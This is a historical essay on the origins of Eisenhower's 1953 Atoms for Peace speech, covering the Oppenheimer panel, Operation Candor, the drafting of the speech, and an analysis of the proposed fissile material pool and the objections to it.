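# Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech: origins, aims and Cold War strategy

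## What nuclear problem did Eisenhower inherit in January 1953?

On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly how destructive nuclear arsenals had become. He proposed that the governments holding them give uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would use the material for peaceful purposes such as generating electricity. The speech and its proposal soon became known as Atoms for Peace.

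Fissile material, which officials in 1953 called "fissionable material", is uranium-235 or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. In a reactor the reaction runs at a steady rate and gives off heat, while in an atomic bomb it grows uncontrollably in a fraction of a second. The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT and killed more than 70,000 people. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, uses an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen nuclei. According to NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), such weapons are a hundred to a thousand times as powerful as atomic bombs.

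The American nuclear monopoly ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. In January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to proceed, and on 1 November 1952 the United States set off its first hydrogen device at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific. In a planning paper put online by ICAAD, a human-rights organisation, officials described an object weighing about 80 tons, which was not a usable weapon. They expected a yield of about five million tons of TNT and thought that hydrogen bombs could enter the stockpile some 18 months after a successful test. Eisenhower won the presidential election three days after the test. He was first briefed on the new weapon on 11 November, according to *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* (Touran, 2019), a reader's summary of the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made the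 country's nuclear weapons. In its written report, the AEC informed him that the island used for the test was "missing".

### The deadlock at the United Nations

Both governments had said since 1946 that they wanted atomic energy under international control. They disagreed about what should come first.

The American plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs, did much to shape their report. He wanted an international authority with power over both weapons and peaceful uses, because both use the same materials. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan at the UN, then revised it and added conditions that the Soviet government found unacceptable, as Borghi (2019) recounts in *Political Authority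 or Atomic Celebrity*. The best known barred the great powers from using their vetoes to shield violators from punishment.

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after control and inspection were working. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty banning atomic weapons first, with control to follow. Either order would have put most of the risk on one side. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project under the Baruch Plan while the Americans still had their bombs. The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to scrap its one great military advantage, relying only on the promise of a closed state.

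Neither side changed its position much in the next six years, although the Soviet test of 1949 had removed most of the technical basis for a plan designed to stop a second country from getting the bomb. In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France proposed that governments disclose all their forces and weapons in stages, with inspectors verifying each stage. They also proposed keeping the Baruch Plan, by then the UN majority's plan, as the basis for atomic control unless someone found a better one. According to an official chronology that ICAAD also hosts, the Soviet Union rejected these proposals on 16 November and called for a convention prohibiting atomic weapons. It rejected the Western proposals again in August 1952, and in April 1953 the General Assembly noted the impasse.

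Vannevar Bush, who had organised American military science during the war, said in May 1952 that Communist rejection of the American plan had strengthened public support for the atomic programme and made large appropriations possible.

### The Oppenheimer panel and the hydrogen test

Bush was speaking at an early meeting of the State Department Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, which Acheson, by then Secretary of State, had set up in April 1952. Its five members were Bush, head of the Carnegie Institution of Washington; Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study at Princeton; John Sloan Dickey, president of Dartmouth College; Joseph E. Johnson, head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Allen Dulles, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, whose brother John Foster Dulles would become Eisenhower's Secretary of State. Dickey and Johnson were both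 former State Department officials.

Acheson wanted advice on the American position in the UN Disarmament Commission, which had inherited the stalled talks, but the panel almost at once took up a larger question. In a private session on 6 May, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952), the members made Oppenheimer chairman and decided to ask whether serious work on disarmament could do anything at all for American security. Oppenheimer thought the answer might well be no. The members did not see how the government's existing disarmament staffs could help, and agreed to seek their own executive secretary, McGeorge Bundy, a young associate professor of government at Harvard. Bundy kept the panel's minutes, and he and Oppenheimer later wrote most of its final report.

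The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record the idea behind the panel's first piece of advice. Bush suggested, only as an illustration, that the United States might promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. The Americans would learn whether the Soviets kept their word without inspecting Soviet territory. John Ferguson of the department's planning staff objected that any agreement without inspection would undercut the American case that disclosure and verification must come first.

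Later that month the panel began to consider the idea seriously, and by early September it had submitted a paper, "The Timing of the Thermonuclear Test", urging the government to postpone the November explosion. The members argued that an American success would prove to Soviet scientists that a hydrogen bomb was possible and give their government an urgent reason to build one. Hydrogen bombs on both sides might well leave the United States worse off, because the West had more large cities to lose and the Soviets could get more destruction from their smaller supply of fissile material. Each country could detect the other's tests from outside, so a test ban needed no inspectors. Bush also told Acheson in person that a test days before an election would hand the next president a more dangerous world he had no part in choosing.

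Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, argued against a ban. He expected the Soviets to use it to catch up in the laboratory and then break it, and he doubted that outside monitoring would always be good enough. He also hoped that an American lead in hydrogen bombs might frighten Moscow into an agreement. At a National Security Council meeting in October, Acheson and the Secretary of Defense, Robert Lovett, dismissed the panel's proposal, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers on it. Truman never saw the proposal. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, nine months after the American test, which suggests that its scientists had not waited for an American example. This weakens the panel's first argument, though not its point about inspection.

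By then the members had begun to wonder whether they should write a general report at all. According to a memorandum at the Truman Library (1952), they feared that newspaper columnists such as the Alsop brothers would keep prying until the contents leaked. Allen Dulles called on Acheson on 2 September to arrange a discussion of the question. A week later, in the State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), officials insisted that disarmament must not become "a political football", but did not want to appear to be suppressing anything the panel wrote. The report reached Acheson around 9 January 1953, less than two weeks before the Truman administration ended.

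### "Armaments and American Policy"

The report, "Armaments and American Policy", stayed secret for years. It is document 67 in the chapter *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy* of the State Department's published diplomatic record for 1952–1954. Its central argument was about what happens to a lead in bombs as both stockpiles grow.

Since 1949, American policy had been to stay ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. The panel held that this would soon stop working, because the Soviets needed only enough bombs to wreck the United States, however many the Americans had. Once the Soviets had that many, building more American bombs could increase the destruction of the Soviet Union but could not save an American city. The panel's members called this point "enoughness", and Allen Dulles was especially anxious for the public to understand it.

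In April 1950 NSC 68, a strategy paper for the National Security Council, had set the danger mark at 200 Soviet bombs, a stockpile it projected for the middle of 1954. In passages that NuclearPolicy101 reproduces, the panel estimated that the Soviet Union might be able to destroy the American economy "beyond the hope of recovery" with as few as 600 bombs, or might need as many as 15,000. It could have the lower number in a few years and the higher one within two decades. The number of bombs needed for an American knockout blow against the Soviet Union already ran "well into four figures".

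Air defence explains part of that spread. The panel thought the United States would be lucky to shoot down one attacking bomber in five with its existing defences, and would be pleasantly surprised if it ever managed four in five. That improvement would cut the share of bombers getting through from 80 per cent to 20, so an attacker would need four times as many bombs. The high estimate is 25 times the low one, so the rest of the gap must come from other assumptions, such as how many hits an industrial economy could survive. The estimates are too imprecise to show when the danger would arrive. But the panel thought even the highest number was within Soviet reach, so good defences could only delay the danger.

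The panel thought that two countries able to destroy each other might enjoy "a strange stability", since everyone would understand that starting a war was suicide. Its members did not trust this to last by itself, because statesmen would have to reject rash action "not just once, but every time". They worried most about the period before both countries had that power. Neither government would know exactly when the other had enough bombs, and one of them might strike early to keep its advantage, only to discover that it was already too late. Hydrogen bombs would give both countries the power to destroy each other sooner.

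The panel made five recommendations. The first, quoted by Touran, was "a policy of candor toward the American people". The panel wanted the government to tell the public what nuclear weapons could do, how fast both stockpiles were growing and why a lead would not protect them. Eisenhower liked this advice best, and it led to Operation Candor, his administration's plan for speeches and broadcasts about the arms race. The second recommendation was to talk more openly with allies about nuclear matters. The third was to do more to defend North America against air attack, which would raise the number of bombs the Soviets needed.

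The panel's fourth recommendation was to disengage from the UN disarmament talks. Its members thought the talks had become dominated by slogans, and that the differences between the two systems and Soviet deceit left little hope of a treaty. Nitze had told them in May that the Russians probably valued the Disarmament Commission as a propaganda forum and did not want progress there. He had also maintained that the American proposals were serious, but the panel evidently decided that it was futile to make them in that forum. The fifth recommendation was to improve communication with the Soviet government.

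Arms control could still be pursued outside the UN talks, and in an annex the panel sketched a more modest agreement than Baruch's. The members reasoned that atomic bombs could be decisive only in large numbers, so a treaty needed only to cut stockpiles and bomber fleets until neither country had to fear a sudden knockout blow. They admitted that such a treaty would not prevent all use of atomic weapons, but it would be easier to verify than abolition. A few dozen hidden bombs would defeat a ban but would not be enough for a knockout blow, so inspection could be light enough for Moscow to consider.

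### What Oppenheimer could publish

Oppenheimer made part of this case outside the government. In February 1953 he gave an off-the-record talk at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, and that spring he showed the White House a draft of an article based on it. The article, *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (Oppenheimer, 1953), appeared in the July issue of *Foreign Affairs*. In it he did not mention the panel and could not print its estimates. He told readers that he had to describe the arms race "without revealing anything".

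Oppenheimer guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind the United States and working on perhaps half the scale that the Americans had reached four years earlier. He wrote that this sounded reassuring but would be little comfort in ten years, when America's twenty-thousandth bomb "will not in any deep strategic sense offset their two-thousandth". He compared the two powers to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. On air defence, he could cite General Hoyt Vandenberg's estimate that the country might with luck intercept 20 or 30 per cent of an attack, which was close to the panel's own figure.

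Oppenheimer called for candour at home, candour with allies and better continental defence, which were the panel's first three recommendations. He mentioned talks with Moscow only as an example of what belonged in official discussion. He said nothing about leaving the UN negotiations, though he described the American proposals of 1946 as long dead.

Oppenheimer argued mainly for candour. Some people worried that facts about the stockpile would help the enemy, but he replied that the enemy already had them and that peace was safer if it did. Others feared that the truth would drive Americans to despair or to preventive war. Oppenheimer thought ignorance was the greater danger, and gave examples of how secrecy had affected people who should have known better. A former president, evidently Truman, had publicly doubted the evidence of Soviet atomic capability after being briefed on it. A senior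 air defence officer had said that protecting the country was not really American policy, because it would interfere with the ability to retaliate.

The article also addressed a problem with the panel's idea of a limited treaty. By the time anyone negotiated one, both countries would have made too much fissile material for anyone to account for all of it. Oppenheimer's answer was to make very deep cuts, backed by air defence, so that any cheating large enough to matter would be too large to hide.

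All of this assumed that the two governments would someday agree to reduce their bombs and bombers. The common pool of uranium and fissile material that Eisenhower proposed in December was a later idea from the White House, and was not in the panel's recommendations or Oppenheimer's article.

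## How did a plan to inform Americans about the bomb become an offer to the world?

Eisenhower received the Oppenheimer panel's report in his first weeks in office. On 18 February 1953 he discussed it with the National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee of senior officials for foreign and military policy, and asked its members to read it by the following week. They disagreed about candour as soon as they met again, as Hewlett and Holl recount in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*.

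Gordon Dean, who chaired the AEC until the end of June, liked the idea because he thought a better understanding of the bomb would do both the Kremlin and the American public good. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, thought the facts would frighten people rather than reassure them. Eisenhower saw merit in both views. He believed that wider understanding of nuclear war would be a step toward peace, but he also valued secrecy, particularly for keeping the Russians off balance. He was still trying to reconcile these aims in December.

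A special committee then met with Vannevar Bush to turn the panel's advice into policy, and on 8 May it endorsed most of that advice in a paper, NSC 151. The panel had wanted the government to publish the number of American bombs and how fast that number was growing. The committee proposed instead to describe the stockpile's growing power in other terms, perhaps as the number of square miles a weapon would devastate, and to confirm that hydrogen bombs were feasible. But it did want Americans to know that the Soviets would have hundreds of bombs by 1955 and more than a thousand a few years later.

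The committee did not expect such news to make people despair or call for a preventive war. It believed an informed public was a democracy's best safeguard against extreme reactions, as long as officials spoke regularly instead of releasing bits of information when pressed.

The committee also had less high-minded reasons for candour. Chernus, in *Candor And Korea*, quotes its hope that candour would win support for "necessary governmental actions", and describes the campaign as psychological warfare on the home front. The administration normally used that term for words and actions meant to change the opinions, morale or policy of foreign governments and peoples. The committee also wanted officials to teach that an atomic weapon "differs only in degree from other weapons", because a public that accepted this would leave the government freer to use its whole arsenal. The earlier panel had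 hoped instead to show Americans that more bombs could not save their cities.

The council discussed NSC 151 on 27 May, and Oppenheimer attended to argue for it. According to johnw in *Project Solarium I*, a history newsletter, he admitted that the problems were very hard but said this was a reason to have many informed people working on them instead of a few. Wilson repeated his objection, and Treasury Secretary George Humphrey agreed that candour would scare the public. Eisenhower leaned toward going ahead but wanted to read a draft speech before deciding. He also ruled that officials should stop mentioning thermonuclear weapons in public and refer only to "atomic weapons", which would have kept the hydrogen bomb, the weapon that troubled him most, out of a campaign of frankness.

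### Jackson's drafts

The job of producing a speech went to Charles Douglas (C.D.) Jackson, a magazine executive from Time-Life. Jackson had worked on psychological warfare under Eisenhower during the Second World War and had written speeches for his 1952 campaign. He was now the president's special assistant for psychological warfare. He had more ideas for selling the administration's policies than Eisenhower wanted, and he consulted friends in New York advertising about how to sell this one. Eisenhower rejected his suggestion to launch the campaign at the dedication of a prototype submarine reactor in Idaho. In mid-June he also rejected a draft speech from the State Department.

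Even so, interest in informing the public about the bomb was growing. On 1 June, in the East Wing theatre of the White House, Eisenhower, the Cabinet, the NSC and the Joint Chiefs of Staff watched a top secret film of the hydrogen test of November 1952. Hewlett and Holl think the film probably helped Operation Candor far more inside the government than Oppenheimer's article did. Dean called for the release of more information about atomic weapons at his last press conference as chairman, and on 8 July Eisenhower told reporters it was time to be more frank with the American people.

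Jackson and his staff wanted to do more than release information. In letters that Chernus quotes, Jackson wanted the public to adjust to "an enduring condition of national emergency". James Lambie, who ran the project, called candidness "a mere tool" for an operation he considered largely inspirational. Sherman Adams, Eisenhower's chief of staff, called it "fiber-toughening for the long pull". None of this involved arms control, and the administration had decided that spring against any serious disarmament initiative.

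Jackson still could not write about the hydrogen bomb without producing a gruesome story of human destruction. His drafts described what Soviet bombers could do to the United States and what American bombers would do in return, and little else. Eisenhower kept rejecting them. He remarked that people could not reach an intelligent understanding in an atmosphere of fear, which was close to what Wilson and Humphrey had said in the spring, but unlike them he still wanted to give the speech.

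Lewis Strauss, who succeeded Dean in July, was a more determined obstacle. He had long distrusted Oppenheimer and regarded Candor as foolish at best and a danger to national security at worst. He could not openly contradict the president, so he worked indirectly. He seems to have helped the journalist Charles Murphy with an article in the August issue of *Fortune* meant to refute Oppenheimer's case. Over cocktails on 4 August he assured Jackson that he did not mind the president speaking to the nation, but objected to "any comparative arithmetic" on American and Soviet stockpiles.

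Four days later Georgi Malenkov, the Soviet premier, announced that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb, and on 12 August American detectors picked up signs of a powerful Soviet test. Strauss and Jackson went to see Eisenhower in New York on 19 August to discuss both the test and Candor. That evening Air Force scientists told Strauss that the explosion had involved a thermonuclear reaction, and Moscow radio announced the test before the United States did. Strauss had to reach Eisenhower, who was flying to Denver, for permission to break the May rule and use the word "thermonuclear" in the American statement.

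After the test, supporters of Candor could argue that there was now less to hide from the Russians and more reason to tell Americans what they faced, while opponents could argue that the country should guard whatever secrets it had left. Eisenhower seems to have seen merit in both arguments, and he told Jackson to keep going.

### Seven broadcasts and a leak

By early September Jackson had a plan for seven television programmes, to begin in October. Eisenhower would open the series with a talk called "The Safety of the Republic in the Atomic Age", and other officials would follow on successive Sundays. A magazine clipping in the CIA's files, *Operation Candor*, gives a line-up:

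| Speakers | Subject |
|---|---|
| President Eisenhower | The state of the world, with some secret facts about American and Soviet atomic strength |
| John Foster Dulles, Secretary of State; Senator Alexander Wiley | Foreign policy, and the need for allies and overseas bases |
| Charles Wilson; Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs; Roger Kyes, Deputy Secretary of Defense | Air defence and military readiness |
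| Allen Dulles, director of the CIA; Lewis Strauss | Soviet atomic strength, including an estimate of the stockpile |
| George Humphrey | Taxes, the budget and the cost of defence |
| Henry Cabot Lodge, ambassador to the UN; Harold Stassen, director of foreign aid | Collective security and the United Nations |
| President Eisenhower | Summing up |

The programme on Soviet strength still needed Eisenhower's approval, and the plan had other weak points. It gave broadcasts to the two Cabinet members who had argued against candour, and asked Strauss to do some of the arithmetic on television that he had objected to in August. Jackson may never have intended all of this. According to Hewlett and Holl, he had deliberately left Wilson out because reporters could easily bait Wilson into saying something rash. Either the magazine had an outdated list or the plan was still changing. J. Edgar Hoover,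 the FBI director, did not want to take part, and an unguarded remark by anyone on live television could have done real damage.

Stewart Alsop, one of the columnists whose prying the Oppenheimer panel had feared, then wrote about the plan in the *Washington Post* on 21 September. The Eisenhower Foundation describes his article in *Newspaper Article on President Eisenhower's Proposed "Operation Candor"*. After it appeared, anything Eisenhower left out would look like a lack of candor.

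Meanwhile, officials were publicly contradicting each other about the Soviet test. Strauss said on 30 September that the Soviets might have skipped some work on ordinary atomic bombs to get to the hydrogen bomb first. A few days later Arthur Flemming, who ran the Office of Defense Mobilization, reported that the Soviet Union could deliver "the most destructive weapon ever devised by man" on American targets. Wilson thought the Soviets were three or four years behind in both hydrogen bombs and the aircraft to carry them. On 7 October Eisenhower ordered officials to clear every statement about thermonuclear weapons with Strauss. The next day he told reporters that he did not intend to disclose the details of American atomic strength. Many of them concluded that Candor had been abandoned. The television series had been dropped, but Eisenhower had never thought that frankness required stockpile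 figures, and he still wanted to give a speech if someone could find a hopeful way to end it.

### Who thought of the pool, and when

By then Eisenhower had suggested an ending himself. On 10 September he was in Washington for the funeral of Chief Justice Fred Vinson. While there, he asked Robert Cutler, his assistant for national security affairs, to pass an idea to Strauss and Jackson. The United States and the Soviet Union could each give the United Nations "X Kilograms of fissionable material" for peaceful uses. This is the earliest known version of the pool, and the sources agree that it came from Eisenhower.

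The sources disagree about when the idea of the pool originated. Jackson traced it to a memorandum that Eisenhower sent Strauss in August 1953. He gave this account in a February 1955 letter to the journalist Merlo Pusey, which the Eisenhower Foundation summarises in *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development*. The State Department's published record suggests September. It lists no August memorandum from Eisenhower to Strauss, but it places a memorandum by Cutler and another from Cutler to Strauss (documents 104 and 105) between papers dated 9 and 14 September.

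The evidence better supports the September date for the message. Strauss's answer is dated 17 September and responds to questions that reached him through Cutler, which fits a message sent the week before much better than a letter sent in August. Jackson was writing from memory about 17 months later, but he may not have been far wrong, since Hewlett and Holl also place the idea in August, during the Denver holiday. Eisenhower most likely had the idea in August, but no one recorded hearing it from him until 10 September.

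Strauss was not impressed at first. He could not see what good it would do for both countries to give away some material while keeping large amounts in bombs, or how anyone would stop an aggressor from seizing what they gave. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's summary in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, he replied that the proposal deserved more study, but that Washington knew too little about Soviet stockpiles and production to make such an agreement practical for the time being.

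On the same day, according to the National Security Council's minutes (1953), Strauss told the council that the old approach to international control, designed for fissile material, would not work for the fuel of hydrogen bombs, which was more plentiful, easier to produce and harder to inspect. The council had already decided not to push the earlier American disarmament proposals while it reviewed them. Dulles was due to address the UN the next day, and the members agreed that he could say the United States was open to new ideas, although they did not yet have one to offer.

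### "Project Wheaties"

Strauss soon warmed to the president's suggestion and, with Eisenhower's approval, began to turn it into a plan. He did not trust his fellow commissioners with such a sensitive matter, so he discussed it with Jackson over breakfasts in September and October at the Metropolitan Club in Washington. The two men named the project Wheaties, after the breakfast cereal. Hewlett and Holl suggest that Strauss may have welcomed the pool as a move away from Oppenheimer's version of candour. A pool also did not require comparing stockpiles.

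The pool was not yet central to the speech. At Eisenhower's request, Jackson asked six senior officials for their own views of Candor, not anything "cooked up by their staffs". He reported to the president on 2 October in a White House memorandum, *Briefing memo for Saturday's "Candor" breakfast* (1953). He wrote that the need for a frank speech was greater than ever but that, as Eisenhower had said, it must contain more than "attack" and "retaliation". It needed "a tremendous lift for the world". The current draft ended by proposing that Soviet and Allied forces withdraw from Germany, which Jackson thought was nowhere near enough. Some of the officials wanted two speeches within a week of each other, the first about the bomb and the second offering hope. Jackson preferred one, because many people who heard the first would miss the second.

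Jackson thought the sections on the bomb and on air defence were nearly finished. "What is missing is the 'package'", he wrote, meaning a set of new proposals to Moscow that would meet three conditions he listed. He suggested that Dulles supply the proposals and that Emmet Hughes, the president's speechwriter, write the whole text. Cutler had sent his message about the pool about three weeks earlier, but Jackson evidently did not yet regard the pool as the missing package.

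Dulles was a poor choice for the job, since he doubted that a public speech was the right way to open a negotiation. In October the State Department drew up a plan for balanced reductions in nuclear and conventional forces, which would have needed months or years of secret diplomacy and could hardly fit into a presidential address. That autumn Dulles and Robert Bowie, his director of policy planning, both wrote memoranda questioning the speech project. Eisenhower did not intend to limit himself to diplomatic channels. He wanted a proposal small enough to be realistic and simple enough for the public to follow. By late October Strauss had given him a plan for the nuclear powers to deliver fissile material regularly to a world agency.

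This settled where Eisenhower would speak. The General Assembly was already meeting in New York, and a speech there would reach a world audience instead of a national one. The UN also suited the new content. Jackson had designed the television series to prepare Americans for a long emergency, but the pool was an offer to other governments, and Eisenhower had originally suggested putting the material in the UN's hands.

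Jackson assembled most of the new text from existing material, taking the grim facts about the arms race from about a dozen Candor drafts, the passages on Europe, Korea and Southeast Asia from the State Department's latest paper, and the hopeful ending from Strauss. On 6 November he read his second draft aloud to Eisenhower, Strauss and Lodge, and they settled the speech's final structure and tone. Revisions continued through late November. The Eisenhower Foundation's summary, *Chronology of the "Atoms for Peace" Project*, shows that Dulles, despite his doubts, worked on the text with Jackson, Strauss and the president. It also describes debates over how to present the proposal.

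The allies saw the draft late. In October Jackson had advised involving few people and using a personal courier from the president for any dealings with allies, instead of coded messages through the embassies. Early in December Eisenhower flew to Bermuda to confer with Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, and French leaders. Jackson later recalled sharing the draft with both delegations before the speech. The Eisenhower Library holds memoranda of meetings at Bermuda on 4 and 5 December, nearly a month after Jackson's reading at the White House. Churchill could still comment on the wording, but Eisenhower had already settled the proposal's main features.

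Moscow had less warning. On 6 December Dulles cabled Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador there, about giving Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, advance notice of the speech. Bohlen replied on 7 December, according to the State Department's list of documents. Eisenhower flew from Bermuda to New York and spoke on the afternoon of 8 December.

### What Eisenhower told the world about the bomb

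The speech kept much of Operation Candor. The Science History Institute's *Atoms for Peace* quotes Eisenhower saying that he had to speak in a new language, "the language of atomic warfare". He then reported that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945. Its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and hydrogen weapons had the force of millions of tons of TNT. The American stockpile had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. A single air group could deliver more destructive power to a target than all the bombs that had fallen on Britain in that war. He also said that the Soviet Union had tested at least one device involving thermonuclear reactions, so the May rule against mentioning such weapons no longer held.

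The speech also kept the panel's central argument but left out its numbers. Eisenhower warned that "even a vast superiority in numbers of weapons" could not by itself prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. In May, Wilson and Humphrey had feared that Americans would panic if they heard this, but Eisenhower now said it publicly, in a speech that ended with a plan for atomic electricity.

Strauss got his way on the numbers. Eisenhower did not say how many bombs the United States had or how fast it was making them. He left out the size of the 1952 hydrogen explosion, which government scientists had put at more than ten million tons of TNT. He also left out any estimate of the Soviet stockpile, though NSC 151 would have allowed the government to tell Americans that it would soon number in the hundreds. A listener who knew the size of the Hiroshima bomb could work out that the largest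 American atomic bombs had passed about 375,000 tons of TNT, but not whether the United States owned a thousand bombs or ten thousand.

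## What was the proposed pool of fissile material, and could it have slowed the arms race?

Eisenhower was as vague about the pool as he was about the stockpile. He gave no quantities, site or date, and left many of the details for others to settle. His proposal takes up only a few paragraphs near the end of the Eisenhower Library's *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953).

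Eisenhower proposed that the governments "principally involved" begin at once to give normal uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an International Atomic Energy Agency, and keep doing so. He said that the Soviet Union must be one of them. Normal uranium, as mined, is less than one per cent uranium-235, so it cannot explode, but it is the raw material for both uranium and plutonium bombs. Each government would give as much as "elementary prudence" allowed, so it could decide for itself how little to give. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small, and he expected governments to set up the agency under the United Nations.

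The agency would store and guard what it received. Eisenhower's only answer to Strauss's worry about seizure was that scientists would find ways to make such a "bank" almost immune to surprise. He thought the agency's more important job would be to allocate the material to agriculture, medicine and above all electricity in parts of the world short of power.

Eisenhower promised to submit to Congress any plan that would give researchers everywhere enough material for their experiments, begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles, show all peoples that the great powers cared more about human aspirations than about armaments, and open a new channel for negotiation. Only reducing the stockpiles would have changed the military position, and a few kilograms of fissile material might have been enough for the other three aims.

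Eisenhower left the ratio of contributions and the procedures to private talks. On 18 November the General Assembly had suggested that the Disarmament Commission consider setting up a subcommittee of the main powers, which would meet in private and report by 1 September 1954. He said the United States was ready to take part immediately.

Eisenhower said the plan's "great virtue" was that it could begin without worldwide inspection and control, the issue that had blocked agreement since 1946. Under a disarmament treaty, each country would have had to know what its rival still owned. With a pool, the agency could weigh and test each contribution on arrival without needing to know how much the contributor had kept. Every government would also keep most of its own weapons, so a rival that gave less than it could spare would not leave the others defenseless.

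### What the gifts would do to the balance

The ratio of contributions determined who would gain. Suppose, for illustration, that one power has 1,000 units of fissile material, its rival has 100, and one unit makes one bomb. The real figures were secret, and Eisenhower claimed only "a great quantitative advantage".

| Larger power gives | Smaller power gives | Stocks left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
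| 0 | 0 | 1,000 and 100 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 980 and 80 | 12.25 to 1 |
| 60 | 20 | 940 and 80 | 11.75 to 1 |
| 200 | 20 | 800 and 80 | 10 to 1 |
| 300 | 20 | 700 and 80 | 8.75 to 1 |

The larger power increases its relative lead whenever the ratio of its contribution to its rival's is lower than the ratio of their stocks. If the larger power has stock A and gives a, and its rival has stock B and gives b, the new ratio (A − a)/(B − b) is greater than A/B exactly when a/b is less than A/B. In this example, the larger power could give nine times as much as its rival and still slightly increase its relative lead.

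American planners had equal gifts in mind. In late February 1954 State Department officials reviewed a draft outline of the agency that called for a Soviet donation equivalent to the American one. Meyers (1954) recorded in *Implementation of President's Proposals on Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* that "equivalent" meant equal in value, so the two countries could give different kinds of fissile material. Equal gifts would still take a larger share of the smaller stock, a fifth compared with a fiftieth of the larger one in the example.

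Proportional contributions would have preserved the balance, but they would have been much harder to arrange. To agree on a ratio of ten to one, the two governments would have had to tell each other how much fissile material they had, and each would have wanted proof, which would have led them back to arguing about inspection.

Both stocks were also growing. If each power makes 50 new units a year, it replaces a contribution of 20 in under five months. Equal production reduces the larger power's relative lead faster than a small pool can restore it. Without a pool, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1 in a year (1,050 units against 150). If each power contributes 20 units once, the ratio still falls to about 7.9:1 (1,030 against 130).

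The Oppenheimer panel cared less about the ratio than about when the Soviets would have enough bombs, perhaps as few as 600. In the example, the smaller power grows from 100 units to 600 in ten years, and a single contribution of 20 units delays it by less than five months. But Eisenhower had asked governments to keep contributing. Giving 20 units every year would cut the smaller power's net growth from 50 units a year to 30, so it would need nearly 17 years to reach 600.

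A pool could have slowed the arms race only if contributions used up a large share of each year's output of fissile material and neither government built more plants to make up for them. The speech proposed no limit on production, and even under those conditions both stockpiles would have kept growing until yearly contributions exceeded yearly production.

### Bowie's analysis

Three weeks after the speech, Robert Bowie, one of its doubters at the State Department, compared the pool with real control of atomic energy. In *Atomic Control Plan*, Bowie (1953) wrote that a complete plan would have to cover the production, storage and use of atomic materials.

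He saw two dangers in production. A government might make material in secret plants, which only a good inspection system could find. It might also seize known plants and use them to make bombs, and the way to prevent that was to stop production or keep the output out of the government's reach. The pool would provide neither safeguard, since governments could set it up "without stopping or inspecting the facilities". It would keep some material out of bombs, but he thought this might well be only a very small part of what countries had and were making.

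Storage would be hardest under a full control plan. The agency would need to hold nearly all the world's stockpile, and no one could be certain that governments had not kept some back. Bowie suggested converting the material into a form that would take a long time and unusual plants to turn back into bombs. He also suggested keeping it somewhere remote, so that other countries could act before a thief became dangerous. A small pool would need similar precautions, but they would matter less, because each country would still have its own stockpile to use against anyone who tried to seize the UN's.

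Research and medicine needed too little fissile material to worry about, but power stations would spread substantial amounts around the world. The risk from them would depend on how easily a government could take material out of a reactor, whether it had the plants to purify it, and how badly its economy needed the electricity. For power stations, the pool would need the same kinds of safeguards as a full control plan.

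Bowie's analysis shows a difficulty in the pool's design, though he did not say whether the pool was worth having. It could start without worldwide inspection because it would be small and would not restrict production, but for the same reasons it would have little effect on the arsenals. If it grew large enough to affect them, governments would have to rely on the agency's guards, and someone would have to monitor the reactors it supplied.

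### The plutonium objection

Soviet officials soon attacked the plan on both points. On 19 March 1954 Dulles gave the Soviet ambassador in Washington an outline of the agency. According to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, an internal draft from 1956, the agency would receive, store and allocate nuclear materials and help countries exchange technical information. It would have laboratories to analyse incoming materials and keep track of the stock.

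Molotov replied in Geneva on 27 April. Most of his memorandum repeated the Soviet demand for a ban on the use of atomic weapons, but it also criticised the pool. He argued that small contributions would not reduce the amount of material going into weapons, and that people who believed they would might stop pressing for a ban. He also said that producing electricity from atomic energy on an industrial scale would increase the supply of bomb material.

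This last argument depends on how reactors produce plutonium. Most of the uranium in ordinary reactor fuel is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which can. Chemists can separate this plutonium from the used fuel for use in bombs. A country that used natural uranium from the pool to generate electricity could therefore also produce material for bombs.

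The American government answered informally on 1 May and at greater length on 9 July. It did not deny that reactors make plutonium, but said that there were ways to prevent governments from diverting material from power reactors, and that some peaceful uses involved no weapon-grade material at all. It also said that the proposal was meant to begin cooperation in one limited field, not to control atomic weapons, in the hope that better relations would make disarmament easier to discuss. The United States would go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary.

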